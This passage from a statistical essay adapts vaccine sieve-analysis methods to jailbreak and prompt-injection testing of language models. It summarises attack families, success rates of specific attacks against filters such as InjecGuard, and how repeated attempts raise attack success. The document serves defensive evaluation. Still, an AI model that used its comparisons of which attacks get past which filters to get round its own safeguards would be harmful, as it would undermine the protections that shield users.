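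When a vaccine contains several strains, each virus has a distance to each strain, and the analyst must choose how to use those distances. Juraska and Gilbert (2013), in *Mark-specific hazard ratio model with multivariate continuous marks*, developed a model that uses all of them at once. Safety training may draw on thousands of attack examples, so using a separate distance to each is impractical. A tester could instead use the distance to the nearest example. The same jailbreak could then be close for one intervention and distant for another that used different examples.

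### The AMP antibody trials

The clearest case of efficacy falling along such a scale comes from trials of an antibody rather than a vaccine. The two Antibody Mediated Prevention (AMP) trials enrolled 4,623 people in the Americas, Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. Every eight weeks, participants received an infusion of either a placebo or VRC01, an antibody that blocks many strains of HIV in the laboratory. *Two Randomized Trials of Neutralizing Antibodies to Prevent HIV-1 Acquisition* (Corey, Gilbert et al., 2021) reported an overall efficacy of 18.1% (95% confidence interval −12.2% to 40.2%).

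Laboratory staff had also measured how well the antibody blocked the viruses that infected participants. Their measure was the IC80, the concentration of antibody needed to block 80% of the virus, so a high IC80 means a resistant virus. The IC80 is not a genetic distance, but it can serve as v in the same way. The trials' analysis plans had set three categories in advance:

| IC80 of the infecting virus | Placebo infections | Antibody infections (twice as many people) | Efficacy (95% confidence interval) |
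|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 μg/ml | 19 | 9 | 75.4% (45.5% to 88.9%) |
| 1 to 3 μg/ml | 10 | 19 | 4.2% (−108.7% to 56.0%) |
| Above 3 μg/ml | 35 | 70 | 3.3% (−48.0% to 36.8%) |

The antibody prevented most infections with sensitive viruses and apparently no infections with other viruses. The trials' designers had expected it to work against viruses with an IC80 of up to 10 μg/ml, which included 65% to 81% of the strains in laboratory collections. But it worked only against viruses with an IC80 below 1 μg/ml, and only about 30% of the viruses in the placebo group were that sensitive. This probably explains the poor overall result.

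The efficacy estimates depend heavily on where the boundaries are set. A single boundary at 1 μg/ml would give an efficacy of about 75% below it and 2% above it. Moving the boundary to 3 μg/ml would change these estimates to about 52% and 3% for the same infections, and the antibody would look moderately effective against a wider range of viruses than it was.

Corey and Gilbert also estimated a smooth curve, in which efficacy exceeded 80% for viruses with an IC80 below 0.3 μg/ml and fell to zero at about 5 μg/ml. The curve suggests a gradual decline, while the table suggests a sudden drop at 1 μg/ml. The middle category had only 29 infections, too few to tell which is right.

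Measuring an IC80 requires laboratory work on every virus, so researchers also looked for a substitute in the genetic sequence. Juraska, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared many candidates in *Prevention efficacy of the broadly neutralizing antibody VRC01 depends on HIV-1 envelope*. In both trials, the candidate most strongly related to efficacy was how far the antibody's binding site on the virus had diverged from the same site in the most sensitive known strains. In the African trial, efficacy was also related to a Hamming distance over 50 positions involved in binding, with each mismatch weighted by its chemistry.

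Another approach is to predict resistance from the sequence. *Application of the SLAPNAP statistical learning tool to broadly neutralizing antibody HIV prevention research* (Williamson, Magaret and colleagues, 2023) describes software that learns to do this from laboratory data on other viruses. For VRC01, its score for telling sensitive from resistant viruses was 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions with that much error will make a real sieve effect harder to detect. But because the prediction method comes from outside the trial, researchers can choose it in advance and run far fewer tests than if they searched the whole sequence.

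The slope can also depend on how strongly a person responds to a vaccine. *Immune correlates analysis of antibody responses against SARS-CoV-2 variants in the ENSEMBLE vaccine efficacy trial* estimated how efficacy varied with distance for people with different antibody levels after a COVID-19 vaccine. Efficacy was lowest and roughly flat among people with no detectable antibodies, while among those with high levels it was highest against close variants and fell steeply with distance. This pattern is only suggestive, because statistical tests generally did not confirm that the role of antibodies changed with distance. A developer could look for the same pattern by comparing models that received different amounts of safety training.

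### Four ways to measure the distance between prompts

Prompts have no standard counterpart to an aligned protein sequence. At least four measures are possible:

- **Attack family.** The distance is 0 if the prompt belongs to a family used in training, such as role-play, and 1 if it does not.
- **Wording.** Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It resembles Hamming distance but also works on texts of different lengths.
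- **Embedding.** A language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The distance is the gap between the lists.
- **Mechanism.** Experts judge which weakness the attack exploits. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, cite earlier work that describes two: a conflict between being helpful and being safe, and abilities that safety training failed to cover.

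Two hypothetical prompts show how these measures differ. Suppose the training examples include a role-play prompt in English. Prompt X copies it word for word but encodes the harmful request. Prompt Y makes the same request in another language, through a role-play with different characters.

| Measure | Prompt X (similar wording, new mechanism) | Prompt Y (new wording, same mechanism) |
|---|---|---|
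| Attack family | Unclear, since it combines two families | Near |
| Wording | Near | Far |
| Embedding | Probably near | Probably near, if the embedding handles both languages |
| Mechanism | Far | Near |

Edit distance is misleading for both prompts as a measure of whether the model has learned to resist attacks on the underlying weakness. An embedding may do well on Y, but for the wrong reason. Much of a prompt's meaning is the request itself, so two prompts with the same goal may look close even if the attacks have nothing in common. Comparing each prompt only with training examples that have the same goal would reduce this problem.

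Mechanism classifies both prompts sensibly, but it isn't always the best measure. A filter that looks for familiar phrases might block X and miss Y, and edit distance would then predict its failures better. The right measure depends on what the intervention has learned, which the tester doesn't yet know. A good test would therefore include prompts like X and Y and record both wording and mechanism, much as Juraska and Gilbert use several distances at once. The following efficacies are invented:

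| | Familiar mechanism | New mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | 90% | 80% |
| Different wording | 35% | 25% |

This intervention's efficacy depends mostly on wording. A tester who compared only the top left and bottom right cells would see efficacy fall from 90% to 25% but could not tell why.

Published results on filters suggest that no single ranking of attacks will suit every defence. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* measured how many prompts from each attack got past several filters, with both the prompt and the response open to inspection. If a filter catches successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often, its efficacy is one minus the share that gets past. For attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, the efficacies of two filters were:

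| Attack | OpenAI's moderation filter | InjecGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Requests disguised as programming tasks | 24% | 100% |
| Requests rewritten by another language model | 71% | 29% |

Each filter did well on the attacks where the other did badly. A scale that placed the programming attack far from ordinary jailbreaks would fit the first filter's results but predict the opposite of the second's. Distance therefore has to be measured from the training examples of a particular defence, just as it is measured from the strain used in a particular vaccine.

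Judging how an attack works takes expertise, and experts may disagree. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju avoided some of this difficulty by designing 13 techniques around the type of defence each was meant to defeat. On three commercial models, success weighted by severity was 13% for techniques aimed at literal checks of the prompt and 72% to 79% for those aimed at checks of the output. Efficacy can't be calculated from these success rates because there was no undefended version for comparison. The companies also keep their defences secret, so matching techniques to defences is partly guesswork.

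The AMP trials suggest an alternative that relies less on judgement. A tester could train a small classifier on the developer's attack examples, run it on every test prompt, and use its uncertainty as the distance. This would be roughly comparable to the IC80, which also measures resistance in a separate system before the main test. The method is untried, and its value would depend on whether the small classifier and the defended model learn similar things from the same examples.

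### Variation within one attack family

Treating a whole attack family as a single point on the scale is risky. Maple and colleagues tested 36 variants of one encoding attack, made by combining six values of each of two settings. They tried every variant once on each of 100 goals:

| Model | Best variant | Average variant | Goals reached by at least one variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
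| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

On Mistral-7B, the best variant succeeded about five times as often as the average one, and 15 of the 36 variants never succeeded. Small changes in a setting sometimes had large effects. The variant that did best on Mistral-7B succeeded on only 1% of goals on Llama-3.1-8B, but changing one setting by one step raised this to 17%, the highest rate on that model.

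A tester who puts one variant of an attack into the training set and labels the whole family "familiar" could be averaging over very different cases, so labels and distances should apply to individual variants. Variants that never succeed on the undefended model should stay out of the efficacy estimate, because training can't reduce a success rate of zero.

Maple and colleagues conclude that different variants succeed on different goals. The 100% success rate on Mistral-7B is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it comes from 36 attempts on each goal, while the best variant had only one. If the best variant had an 81% chance of succeeding on any goal at each attempt, four attempts with it would succeed on 99.9% of goals. Real goals differ in difficulty, so four would probably not be enough. Running the best variant 36 times on each goal would show how much of the gain comes from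 using different variants and how much from repeated attempts.

### Evidence on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

The 2024 *Rapid Response* study is still the best direct comparison. Under its strongest defence, unseen variants kept 16 times as much of their original success rate as familiar attacks did, but the defence still cut the unseen variants' success rate by more than 90%. In the AMP trials, the corresponding ratio between the most resistant and the most sensitive viruses was about four. A defence can therefore be highly selective and still protect well against both familiar and unseen attacks. But the unseen attacks were variants of the six strategies that the defences had adapted to, so the result covers only short distances from the training attacks and doesn't show what happens with an entirely new strategy.

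Other evidence is harder to place on the curve. The *AttentionSwitch* defence rejected almost the same share of attacks whether or not its training included jailbreaks, but that result is an average over all attacks. If the test contained many families, a large gain on the two families used in training could almost disappear in the average. Young's comparison of public and new prompts seems to show that distance matters, but the new prompts may have been harder.

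The filter study weakly suggests broad protection. Prompt Guard, a classifier trained on adversarial prompts, flagged at least 99% of the prompts from each of nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. A filter that flags most prompts of any kind would produce the same result, so this figure needs to be read alongside the rate at which Prompt Guard flags harmless prompts.

Holding some attack families out of training gives better evidence, but the held-out families may simply be harder to defend against. To separate the two effects, the developer can train one version of the model on families A and B and another on C and D. The tester then runs all four families against both versions and the undefended model. Suppose efficacy against A is 90% when A is in training and 60% when it isn't, while efficacy against C is 70% when C is in training and 40% when it isn't. Family C is harder to defend against, but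 training on a family adds 30 percentage points in both cases. If the developer had trained only on A and B, efficacy would have been 90% against A and 40% against C, and the tester couldn't have told that 30 points of the 50-point gap came from training and 20 from difficulty.

### Choosing the measure before seeing the results

With four measures of distance and three possible boundaries for each, a tester can divide attacks into near and far in twelve ways. If the intervention had no sieve effect and the twelve tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 46%. The tests would overlap, so the real chance would be lower, though still well above 5%.

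An analyst can also bias the result by using the same data to choose the distance measure and to test it. In the HVTN 505 vaccine trial, deCamp and colleagues found that the vaccine group's relative risk rose with distance over all 432 positions that they could align reliably (p = 0.0077) and over 93 positions that certain antibodies touch (p = 0.012). The strongest result (p = 0.00046) came from 54 positions in regions where the same viruses had already shown significant differences between the groups. Choosing positions this way makes the groups more likely to differ in total distance, so this p-value overstates the evidence.

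A tester can easily make the equivalent mistake with jailbreaks by looking for what the successful prompts have in common and then deciding that they exploit an unfamiliar mechanism. Efficacy against "unfamiliar" attacks will then be low almost by definition. To prevent this, the people who judge mechanism should label every prompt before anyone knows which ones succeed.

The written plan should specify the distance measure, the training examples from which distance is measured, and the boundaries or bandwidth. It should also specify how to treat prompts that combine several attacks, and whether the test is for a decline or any change. An analyst who later finds a better measure can still test it, but only on new prompts.

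## Repeated attempts on the same target

Estimating efficacy at each distance takes many successful attacks, and the easiest way to collect more is to attack the same goals again. But a tester learns much less from a hundred attempts on one goal than from one attempt on each of a hundred goals, because some goals are far easier than others. Repetition also changes what efficacy means. An intervention that halves the success rate of every attempt can look almost useless after a hundred attempts, and when attack variants differ in strength, this can create the appearance of a sieve effect where there is none.

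### How much information repetition adds

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how much attempts on the same goal resemble one another:

ρ = (variance of the success rate between goals) ÷ (p(1 − p))

Here p is the average success rate of a single attempt. ρ is 0 if all goals are equally easy and 1 if each goal is either always or never achieved, in which case attempts after the first achieve no additional goals. Suppose attempts succeed 80% of the time on half the goals and never on the other half. Then p is 40%, the variance between goals is 0.16, and ρ is 0.16 ÷ (0.4 × 0.6), or 0.67.

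The design effect is the factor by which this resemblance inflates the variance of an estimated success rate, compared with the same number of attempts on separate goals. With m attempts on each goal:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 goals, 100 attempts per goal and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 30.7, so the 5,000 attempts carry as much information as about 163 attempts on separate goals. If the success rate is 20%, its standard error is 3.1 percentage points, whereas treating all 5,000 attempts as independent would give 0.6 points.

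| Goals | Attempts per goal | Total attempts | Equivalent independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 135 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 163 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,351 |

With 50 goals and ρ = 0.3, repeated attempts can give no more information than 167 independent ones (50 ÷ 0.3), however many are made. Spreading the same 5,000 attempts over 500 goals gives about eight times as much information.

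The design effect applies to a success rate on one model. A paired comparison of two models on the same goals loses less precision. If training halves the success rate of every goal, almost any 50 goals will show an efficacy near 50%. Variation in efficacy from goal to goal limits the comparison, and more attempts on the same goals can't average it out. Resampling whole goals instead of single attempts gives a confidence interval that accounts for this variation.

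### Predicting success after many attempts

The beta-binomial model uses two numbers, α and β, to describe how difficulty varies across goals. Each goal has its own success rate per attempt, drawn from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Given that rate, the goal's number of successes in n attempts follows a binomial distribution. The average rate is α ÷ (α + β), and ρ is 1 ÷ (α + β + 1). When α and β are both small, most goals are either very easy or very hard.

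Feng and colleagues used this model to predict ASR@N from a much smaller test. Their method, SABER, rests on an approximation for large N:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α)

The constant C depends on α and β. The left side is the share of goals that survive N attempts, so ten times as many attempts divide the survivors by 10^α. If α is 0.37, that is a factor of 2.3, and if α is 0.16, only 1.4. (A remark in the paper that risk grows quickly when α is small has this backwards.)

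The version of SABER that performed best starts from the observed ASR@n and uses the model only for what comes after:

Predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^α

In a hypothetical case where attacks succeed on 75% of goals within 100 attempts, the predicted share within 1,000 attempts is 89% if α is 0.37 and 83% if α is 0.16.

To test SABER, Feng and colleagues took 159 goals from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They ran three attacks on two models, with two programs as judges, and made 10,000 attempts on each goal for every combination of attack, model and judge. From these records they drew 100 attempts per goal, predicted ASR@1000 and compared the prediction with the actual figure. SABER's average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive method, which treats each goal's observed success rate as its true one.

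The naive method fails mainly on hard goals. If each attempt at a goal has a 0.2% chance of success, there is an 82% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, and the goal's estimated success rate is then zero. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is actually 86%. This error can also distort estimates of intervention efficacy, because a defended model has more such goals. If training cut the success rate of every goal from 0.2% to 0.1%, the naive method would predict an efficacy of about 48% at 1,000 attempts, but the true efficacy would be 27%.

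SABER also underestimated the success rate in nine of the 12 combinations, by up to six points. Its model fitted only nine of the 12 combinations well. In the other three, Feng and colleagues mostly found too many goals with success rates near 0% or 100%.

The model also explains the reversal mentioned in the first section, where one attack on GPT-4.1-mini overtook another as attempts accumulated. The early leader was ADV-LLM, which uses a model trained to write jailbreaks, and the attack that overtook it was text augmentation, which makes random changes to the text. Feng and colleagues' fitted values of α and β imply the following success rates:

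| | ADV-LLM | Text augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| α and β | 0.16 and 0.44 | 0.37 and 2.14 |
| ρ | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| ASR@1, from the model | 27% | 15% |
| ASR@15, from the model | 52% | 56% |
| ASR@1000, from the model | 76% | 90% |
| ASR@1000, measured | 75% | 93% |

For ADV-LLM, the fitted curve puts about a quarter of the goals above a 50% success rate and another quarter below 0.1%. The attack succeeds on the easy goals right away, then makes slow progress. Text augmentation has few easy goals but also fewer that are nearly impossible, so its success rate keeps rising with more attempts. A defence measured only at ASR@1 could therefore look stronger against text augmentation than against ADV-LLM, but fail against text augmentation in use, when attackers can retry.

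Their analysis of budgets has similar implications for planning a study to those of the design effect. With a budget of 10,000 attempts and one plausible pair of values for α and β, they estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 goals. HarmBench doesn't have that many goals, and with a fixed list the only choice is to use all of them and spend the rest of the budget on repetition. Using 80 of the 159 goals raised the average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and using 40 raised it to 2.9.

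### When attempts on a goal are not independent

SABER assumes that attempts on the same goal are independent once the goal's success rate is fixed, so each attempt must use a newly sampled prompt, response and verdict. Feng and colleagues' experiments met this condition by design. Their small errors show that the extrapolation works when attempts are independent, but the experiments didn't test whether real attackers' attempts are.

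*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) describes a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another over several rounds. The attacker sees the earlier responses and changes its approach, while the defender starts afresh each round. The success rate was between 0% and 1% when only the attacker's first turn was scored. That rate is a poor guide to success on later turns, because the attacker writes later prompts in response to what failed.

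Independence can also fail in the opposite direction, when repeated attempts add less than independent ones would. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same response each time, so sending one prompt 100 times adds little to sending it once. A tester who samples ten responses to each of ten prompts has 100 attempts, but those that share a prompt are more alike than those that don't. Once an attack with only 36 settings has tried them all, further attempts can succeed only by chance. In all these cases, a model fitted to a short test will overestimate what further repetition achieves. Recording which prompt each attempt used lets the analyst model correlation within prompts as well as within goals.

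### Leaky and all-or-nothing protection

Vaccine researchers faced the problem of repeated exposure long before jailbreak testers did, and they introduced the distinction between leaky and all-or-nothing protection. Edlefsen's 2012 paper credits the leaky model to Struchiner and colleagues in 1990 and the all-or-nothing model to Halloran and colleagues in 1991.

A leaky vaccine that halves everyone's risk per exposure and an all-or-nothing vaccine that fully protects half the recipients prevent the same share of infections if each person is exposed exactly once. With more exposures, the leaky vaccine protects a smaller share of people, while the all-or-nothing vaccine still protects half. Edlefsen's 2014 paper describes a leaky vaccine that stops half of all otherwise infecting exposures. It protects about half of the people who have one such exposure but only 0.2% (0.5⁹) of those who have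 nine, because it would have to stop all nine.

He therefore separates three kinds of efficacy: the reduction in risk per exposure, the reduction in the share of people infected by the end of the trial, and the reduction in the hazard. For jailbreaks, these correspond to efficacy per attempt, efficacy at N attempts, and the hazard-based efficacy of the competing-risks models. An efficacy percentage is ambiguous without one of these labels.

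Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt on the undefended model has a 2% chance of success, whatever the goal. One intervention halves this chance for every goal, and another blocks half the goals completely.

| Attempts per goal | Undefended ASR | Leaky: ASR | Leaky: efficacy | All-or-nothing: ASR | All-or-nothing: efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 48% | 9% | 50% |
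| 100 | 87% | 63% | 27% | 43% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The two interventions are indistinguishable after one attempt per goal, but after 1,000 attempts, attackers achieve every goal under one intervention and only half under the other.

The leaky intervention still helps at 1,000 attempts, though, because attackers need more attempts to succeed. When success rates are low, halving the chance of success per attempt has almost the same effect as halving the number of attempts, so 200 attempts on the defended model achieve about what 100 achieve on the undefended one. A developer can report this effect using Feng and colleagues' proposed measure, Budget@τ, which is the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate τ. Dividing Budget@τ with the intervention by Budget@τ without it would show how much more work an attacker has to do.

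Real interventions may block some goals completely and lower the chance of success per attempt on others. If training blocked half the goals and halved the chance per attempt on the rest, efficacy would be 75% at one attempt, 63% at 100 and 50% at 1,000. The level at which efficacy flattens is an estimate of the share of goals that are completely protected. Feng and colleagues also extend their model to include a share of goals on which attacks never succeed, so ASR@N levels off below 100%.

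A jailbreak test can show "complete" protection only up to the number of attempts it makes, so the measured level depends on that number. If attacks on a goal succeed once in 100,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts have only about a 1% chance of producing a success, and the tester would count the goal as protected. An attacker who can automate a million attempts would almost certainly succeed.

#### Complete protection against some variants

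Edlefsen's 2012 paper adds a third kind of vaccine, which he calls some-or-none. It gives the people who respond to it complete protection against certain variants and none against others. The narrow intervention in the first section's example is of this kind.

The model separates two reasons why a vaccine may be only partly effective. Some recipients may not respond to it, and others may respond but meet a variant that it doesn't cover. Edlefsen applied the model to position 169 in the RV144 trial and estimated that about a quarter of the infected vaccine recipients would have escaped infection if the vaccine had covered every version of that position. Overall efficacy would then have been about 50% instead of 31%. So even if the sieve effect is real, most of the vaccine's failures had another cause.

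These estimates and the evidence for the effect both depend heavily on the model. On the same infections, a standard test that makes no assumption about how the vaccine works gave a p-value of 0.089, while a test built on the some-or-none model gave about 0.003 when Edlefsen compared the result with randomly reshuffled data. For jailbreaks, a developer could use the same distinction to decide whether to add more attack variants to the training data or to make the existing training work on more goals.

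### How saturation creates a false sieve effect

Leaky protection complicates sieve analysis when variants differ in strength. In another invented example, training halves the success rate per attempt of two variants, from 20% to 10% for the strong one and from 0.2% to 0.1% for the weak one. Efficacy per attempt is 50% against both, so there is no sieve effect.

| Attempts per goal | Strong variant: ASR before and after | Efficacy | Weak variant: ASR before and after | Efficacy |
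|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% and 10% | 50% | 0.2% and 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 89% and 65% | 27% | 2.0% and 1.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% and 100% | 0% | 18% and 10% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 100% and 100% | 0% | 86% and 63% | 27% |

A tester who looked only at the success rate after 100 attempts would report that the training did nothing against the strong variant and halved the success of the weak one. With 200 goals, this difference would be statistically significant. It is caused by saturation. Once an attack succeeds on nearly every goal against both models, ASR@N no longer reflects changes in the chance of success per attempt. Testing more goals would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

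Saturation can also reverse a real sieve effect. Suppose the training data included the strong variant but not the weak one, and training cut the strong variant's success rate from 20% to 2% and the weak variant's from 0.2% to 0.1%. Efficacy per attempt is 90% against the strong variant and 50% against the weak one. Over 100 attempts, efficacy is 13% against the strong variant and 48% against the weak one, so training seems to work better against the variant that was not in the data.

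Testers should therefore compare variants by their success rate per attempt, or report efficacy at several values of N. A real sieve effect normally also appears at small N, before either variant's success rate approaches 100%, so an effect that appears only after one variant has reached that ceiling is probably an artefact.

Measuring a weak variant's success rate per attempt still takes many attempts. If the variant succeeds on 0.2% of attempts against the undefended model, one attempt on each of 200 goals would produce less than one success on average. A hundred attempts on each goal would produce about 40 successes on the undefended model and 20 on the defended one. The 95% confidence interval for efficacy would then run from about 14% to 71%, before any allowance for differences between goals. Testers can repeat attempts to collect enough successes, as long as they calculate efficacy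 from successes per attempt and not from the share of goals on which at least one attempt succeeded.

Converting ASR@N back into a rate per attempt is less reliable. If every goal had the same success rate, the analyst could compare logarithms of the surviving shares, as in the formula from Fay and colleagues in the section on competing risks. But the conversion fails when no goals survive or when success rates differ between goals. If half the goals have a 4% chance per attempt, the other half have none, and training halves the 4%, then ASR@100 falls from 49% to 43%. The formula gives an efficacy of 16%, when the true efficacy per attempt is 50%.

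Efficacy per attempt also has a weakness, because easy goals dominate it. Suppose attacks succeed on 40% of attempts for half the goals and 1% for the other half, and a defence blocks all attacks on the easy goals and none on the hard ones. Efficacy is 98% at one attempt but 61% at 100, because a persistent attacker still reaches most of the hard goals. Comparing results at one attempt is the fairer test of whether variants differ, but results over many attempts are closer to what a determined attacker will experience.

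### What happens when easy goals drop out

Hazard-based methods avoid saturation by including only goals that no attack has yet achieved. This introduces a different distortion, because the remaining goals are harder on average as attempts continue, and their average difficulty rises faster on the undefended model.

Edlefsen's 2014 paper shows this for a leaky vaccine that halves everyone's risk per exposure. In his example, 5% of the participants face about 11 times the risk of the others. The ratio of the vaccine group's hazard to the placebo group's is exactly 0.50 at the start of the trial. By the end, it has risen to 0.527 because infection has removed more high-risk people from the placebo group than from the vaccine group. The vaccine appears to wane although it works as well as it did at the start. The size of the drift depends on how often the high-risk people are exposed. In his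 calculations, the ratio rises by at most 55%, to nearly 0.78, and the drift shrinks again with even more exposure.

Jailbreak goals can vary in susceptibility much more than people do. In this hypothetical test, half the goals have a 40% success rate per attempt on the undefended model and half have 1%. Training halves both rates, and the tester stops attacking each goal after the first success.

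| Attempt | Success among remaining goals, undefended | Success among remaining goals, defended | Apparent efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20.50% | 10.25% | 50% |
| 2nd | 15.72% | 9.19% | 42% |
| 5th | 5.64% | 6.25% | −11% |
| 10th | 1.43% | 2.90% | −103% |
| 30th | 1.00% | 0.53% | 47% |

At the tenth attempt, the defended model seems twice as vulnerable as the undefended one, because only 1% of the goals left on the undefended model are easy, compared with 12% on the defended model. By the 30th attempt, almost no easy goals remain on either model, and the apparent efficacy has nearly returned to 50%.

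Pooling the attempts does not remove the error. If the tester makes up to 100 attempts per goal, stops at the first success, and divides total successes by total attempts, the estimated efficacy is 33%. If the tester makes all 100 attempts on every goal, even after one succeeds, the estimate is the correct 50%. This is another reason to continue past the first success when the budget allows.

#### A false sieve effect among first successes

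The drift produces a false sieve effect when one variant tends to succeed on the easy goals and another on the hard goals. Suppose an attack program tries variants A and B at random on 1,000 goals. On each of the 500 easy goals, an attempt has a 9% chance of succeeding through A and a 1% chance of succeeding through B. On each of the 500 hard goals, the chances are 0.1% and 0.9%. Training halves all four chances, and the tester stops work on each goal at the first success or after 100 attempts.

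| First success | Undefended | Defended | Apparent efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| By variant A | 482 | 467 | 3% |
| By variant B | 335 | 227 | 32% |

Dividing by the number of attempts raises the two efficacies to 28% and 50%, but the gap between them remains. The case-only ratio is 0.70 with or without this adjustment, when it should be 1. The ratio is reliable only while the two variants' hazards stay proportional, and here A's hazard falls sharply once the easy goals are gone.

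Edlefsen concludes that the time and type of each infection generally aren't enough to tell whether efficacy differs between variants or between people, unless everyone has the same risk. He allows people to differ in overall risk only if they all encounter the variants in the same proportions. HIV trials may not meet this condition, since different routes of transmission carry both different risks and different populations of virus.

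He doesn't think this invalidates sieve analysis, and expects the usual methods to be approximately unbiased in many or most vaccine trials. Jailbreak testers can't assume the same, because the share of goals that attackers achieve is often far higher than the share of trial participants who become infected.

Testers can, however, check for the exception. On the undefended model, they can sort goals by how easily attacks succeed on them, then compare each variant's share of the successes between easy and hard goals. If the shares are similar, dropping out will not create a sieve effect. Testers should use separate attempts for sorting the goals and comparing the variants, so that the same lucky or unlucky attempts don't affect both.

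### Models that allow for differences between goals

Statisticians usually handle unequal risk with random effects, which are terms in a model that let each subject have its own baseline. In survival analysis such a term is called a frailty. For a jailbreak test, a simple version would be:

log(success rate of variant v on goal i) = a_v + b_v z + u_i

z is 1 for the defended model and 0 for the undefended one. a_v is the strength of variant v, and u_i is the ease of goal i, which the statistical model treats as a random draw from a normal distribution. Efficacy against variant v is 1 − exp(b_v), and the null hypothesis in the test for a sieve effect is that b_v is the same for every variant. Because the statistical model compares the same goal with and without the defense, the loss of easy goals no longer makes a constant effect look like a changing one.

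This version assumes that if a goal is easy for one variant, it is easy for all of them. The last example violated that assumption, and real goals probably do too, so a better model gives each combination of goal and variant its own term. Efficacy may also vary between goals, which requires another term. Each added term requires more data. Even then, no normal distribution on this scale can represent a goal on which attacks never succeed.

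To address the last difficulty, Shao extended a model by Longini and Halloran to several strains. In the extended model, a vaccine completely protects a share 1 − μ of its recipients against a given strain and multiplies the hazard by θ for the rest, so its efficacy is 1 − μθ. The model covers both leaky vaccines (μ = 1) and all-or-nothing vaccines (θ = 1), so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them beforehand.

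Shao compared this mixture model with the Cox model in simulated trials with two strains, one three times as common as the other. True efficacy was 75% against both, so any sieve effect was a false positive. The results depended on how many unvaccinated people became infected:

- At 10% infected, both models gave nearly correct estimates, whatever the vaccine's mechanism.
- At 90% infected, the Cox model put efficacy against the common strain at about 86% when protection against that strain was all-or-nothing.
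- If protection against the rarer strain was leaky at the same time, the Cox model found a sieve effect in about 28% of the trials, instead of the intended 5%. The mixture model stayed close to 5%.

The mixture model has less statistical power. When a moderate sieve effect existed, the model sometimes detected it only about 60% as often as a simpler model that assumed the right mechanism. That loss is hard to justify in a trial with few infections, but avoiding the false positives matters more in a jailbreak test where attacks succeed on most goals.

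The model estimates overall efficacy much better than it identifies the mechanism. Shao applied it to two trials of a dengue vaccine, in Asia and Latin America, where fewer than 10% of the placebo group fell ill. Its efficacy estimates against all four types of the virus were within one percentage point of the Cox model's. For one type, efficacy was similar in the two trials (52% in Asia and 55% in Latin America), but the model estimated that the vaccine made 52% of recipients completely immune in Asia and only 14% in Latin America. The same vaccine is unlikely to have worked in such different ways. When few people have even one infection, the data contain almost no information about how repeated exposure would have affected them.

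Jailbreak testers are better placed, because they can attack every goal a hundred times on both models and see whether its success rate fell partway or to zero. But they can't use Shao's statistical model unchanged. The version in the simulations assumes that all unvaccinated people are equally susceptible to a given strain, whereas goals differ widely in how often attacks succeed before safety training. It also assumes that the vaccine never raises anyone's risk, but some safety training makes a model more likely to answer certain requests. A statistical model for jailbreaks would have to combine Shao's parameter for the share of cases that are completely protected with a separate baseline success rate for each goal.

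### Success by number of attempts in developers' reports

Some system cards, the documents in which AI developers describe a new model's tests and known risks, now give attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat describes such figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. They concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, but the statistics of repeated attempts are the same for both.

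In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards, so the safeguards' efficacy cannot be calculated there. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacks would have succeeded at least once on more than 78.6% of targets by the eighth attempt. They took about 200 attempts to reach that level, which suggests that some targets were much harder than others. A beta-binomial model that matches both figures has a within-target correlation (ρ) of about 0.38, so hundreds of attempts on each target give a much less precise estimate of the average success rate than the same number of independent attempts would.

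At 200 attempts, the safeguards' efficacy was 27%. Together with the figures without safeguards, this result is consistent with two very different explanations. The safeguards might protect 27% of the targets completely and do nothing for the rest. Or they might be leaky, in which case the same beta-binomial model implies that they block about 91% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The success rate of a single attempt with safeguards would be about 13% in the first case and 1.6% in the second. These rough calculations assume that the attacker did not adapt, but they show that readers can't tell such explanations apart if a system card gives efficacy at only one number of attempts.

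Developers also test single messages separately from longer conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Over several turns, it performed about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. Each response in a conversation depends on the earlier turns, so the turns are not independent attempts and neither result predicts the other. To support a sieve analysis, a system card would need to report the number of goals for each attack variant and its success rate after one attempt and after several larger numbers of attempts, with and without the safeguard.

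## Many samples per target: methods from within-host diversity

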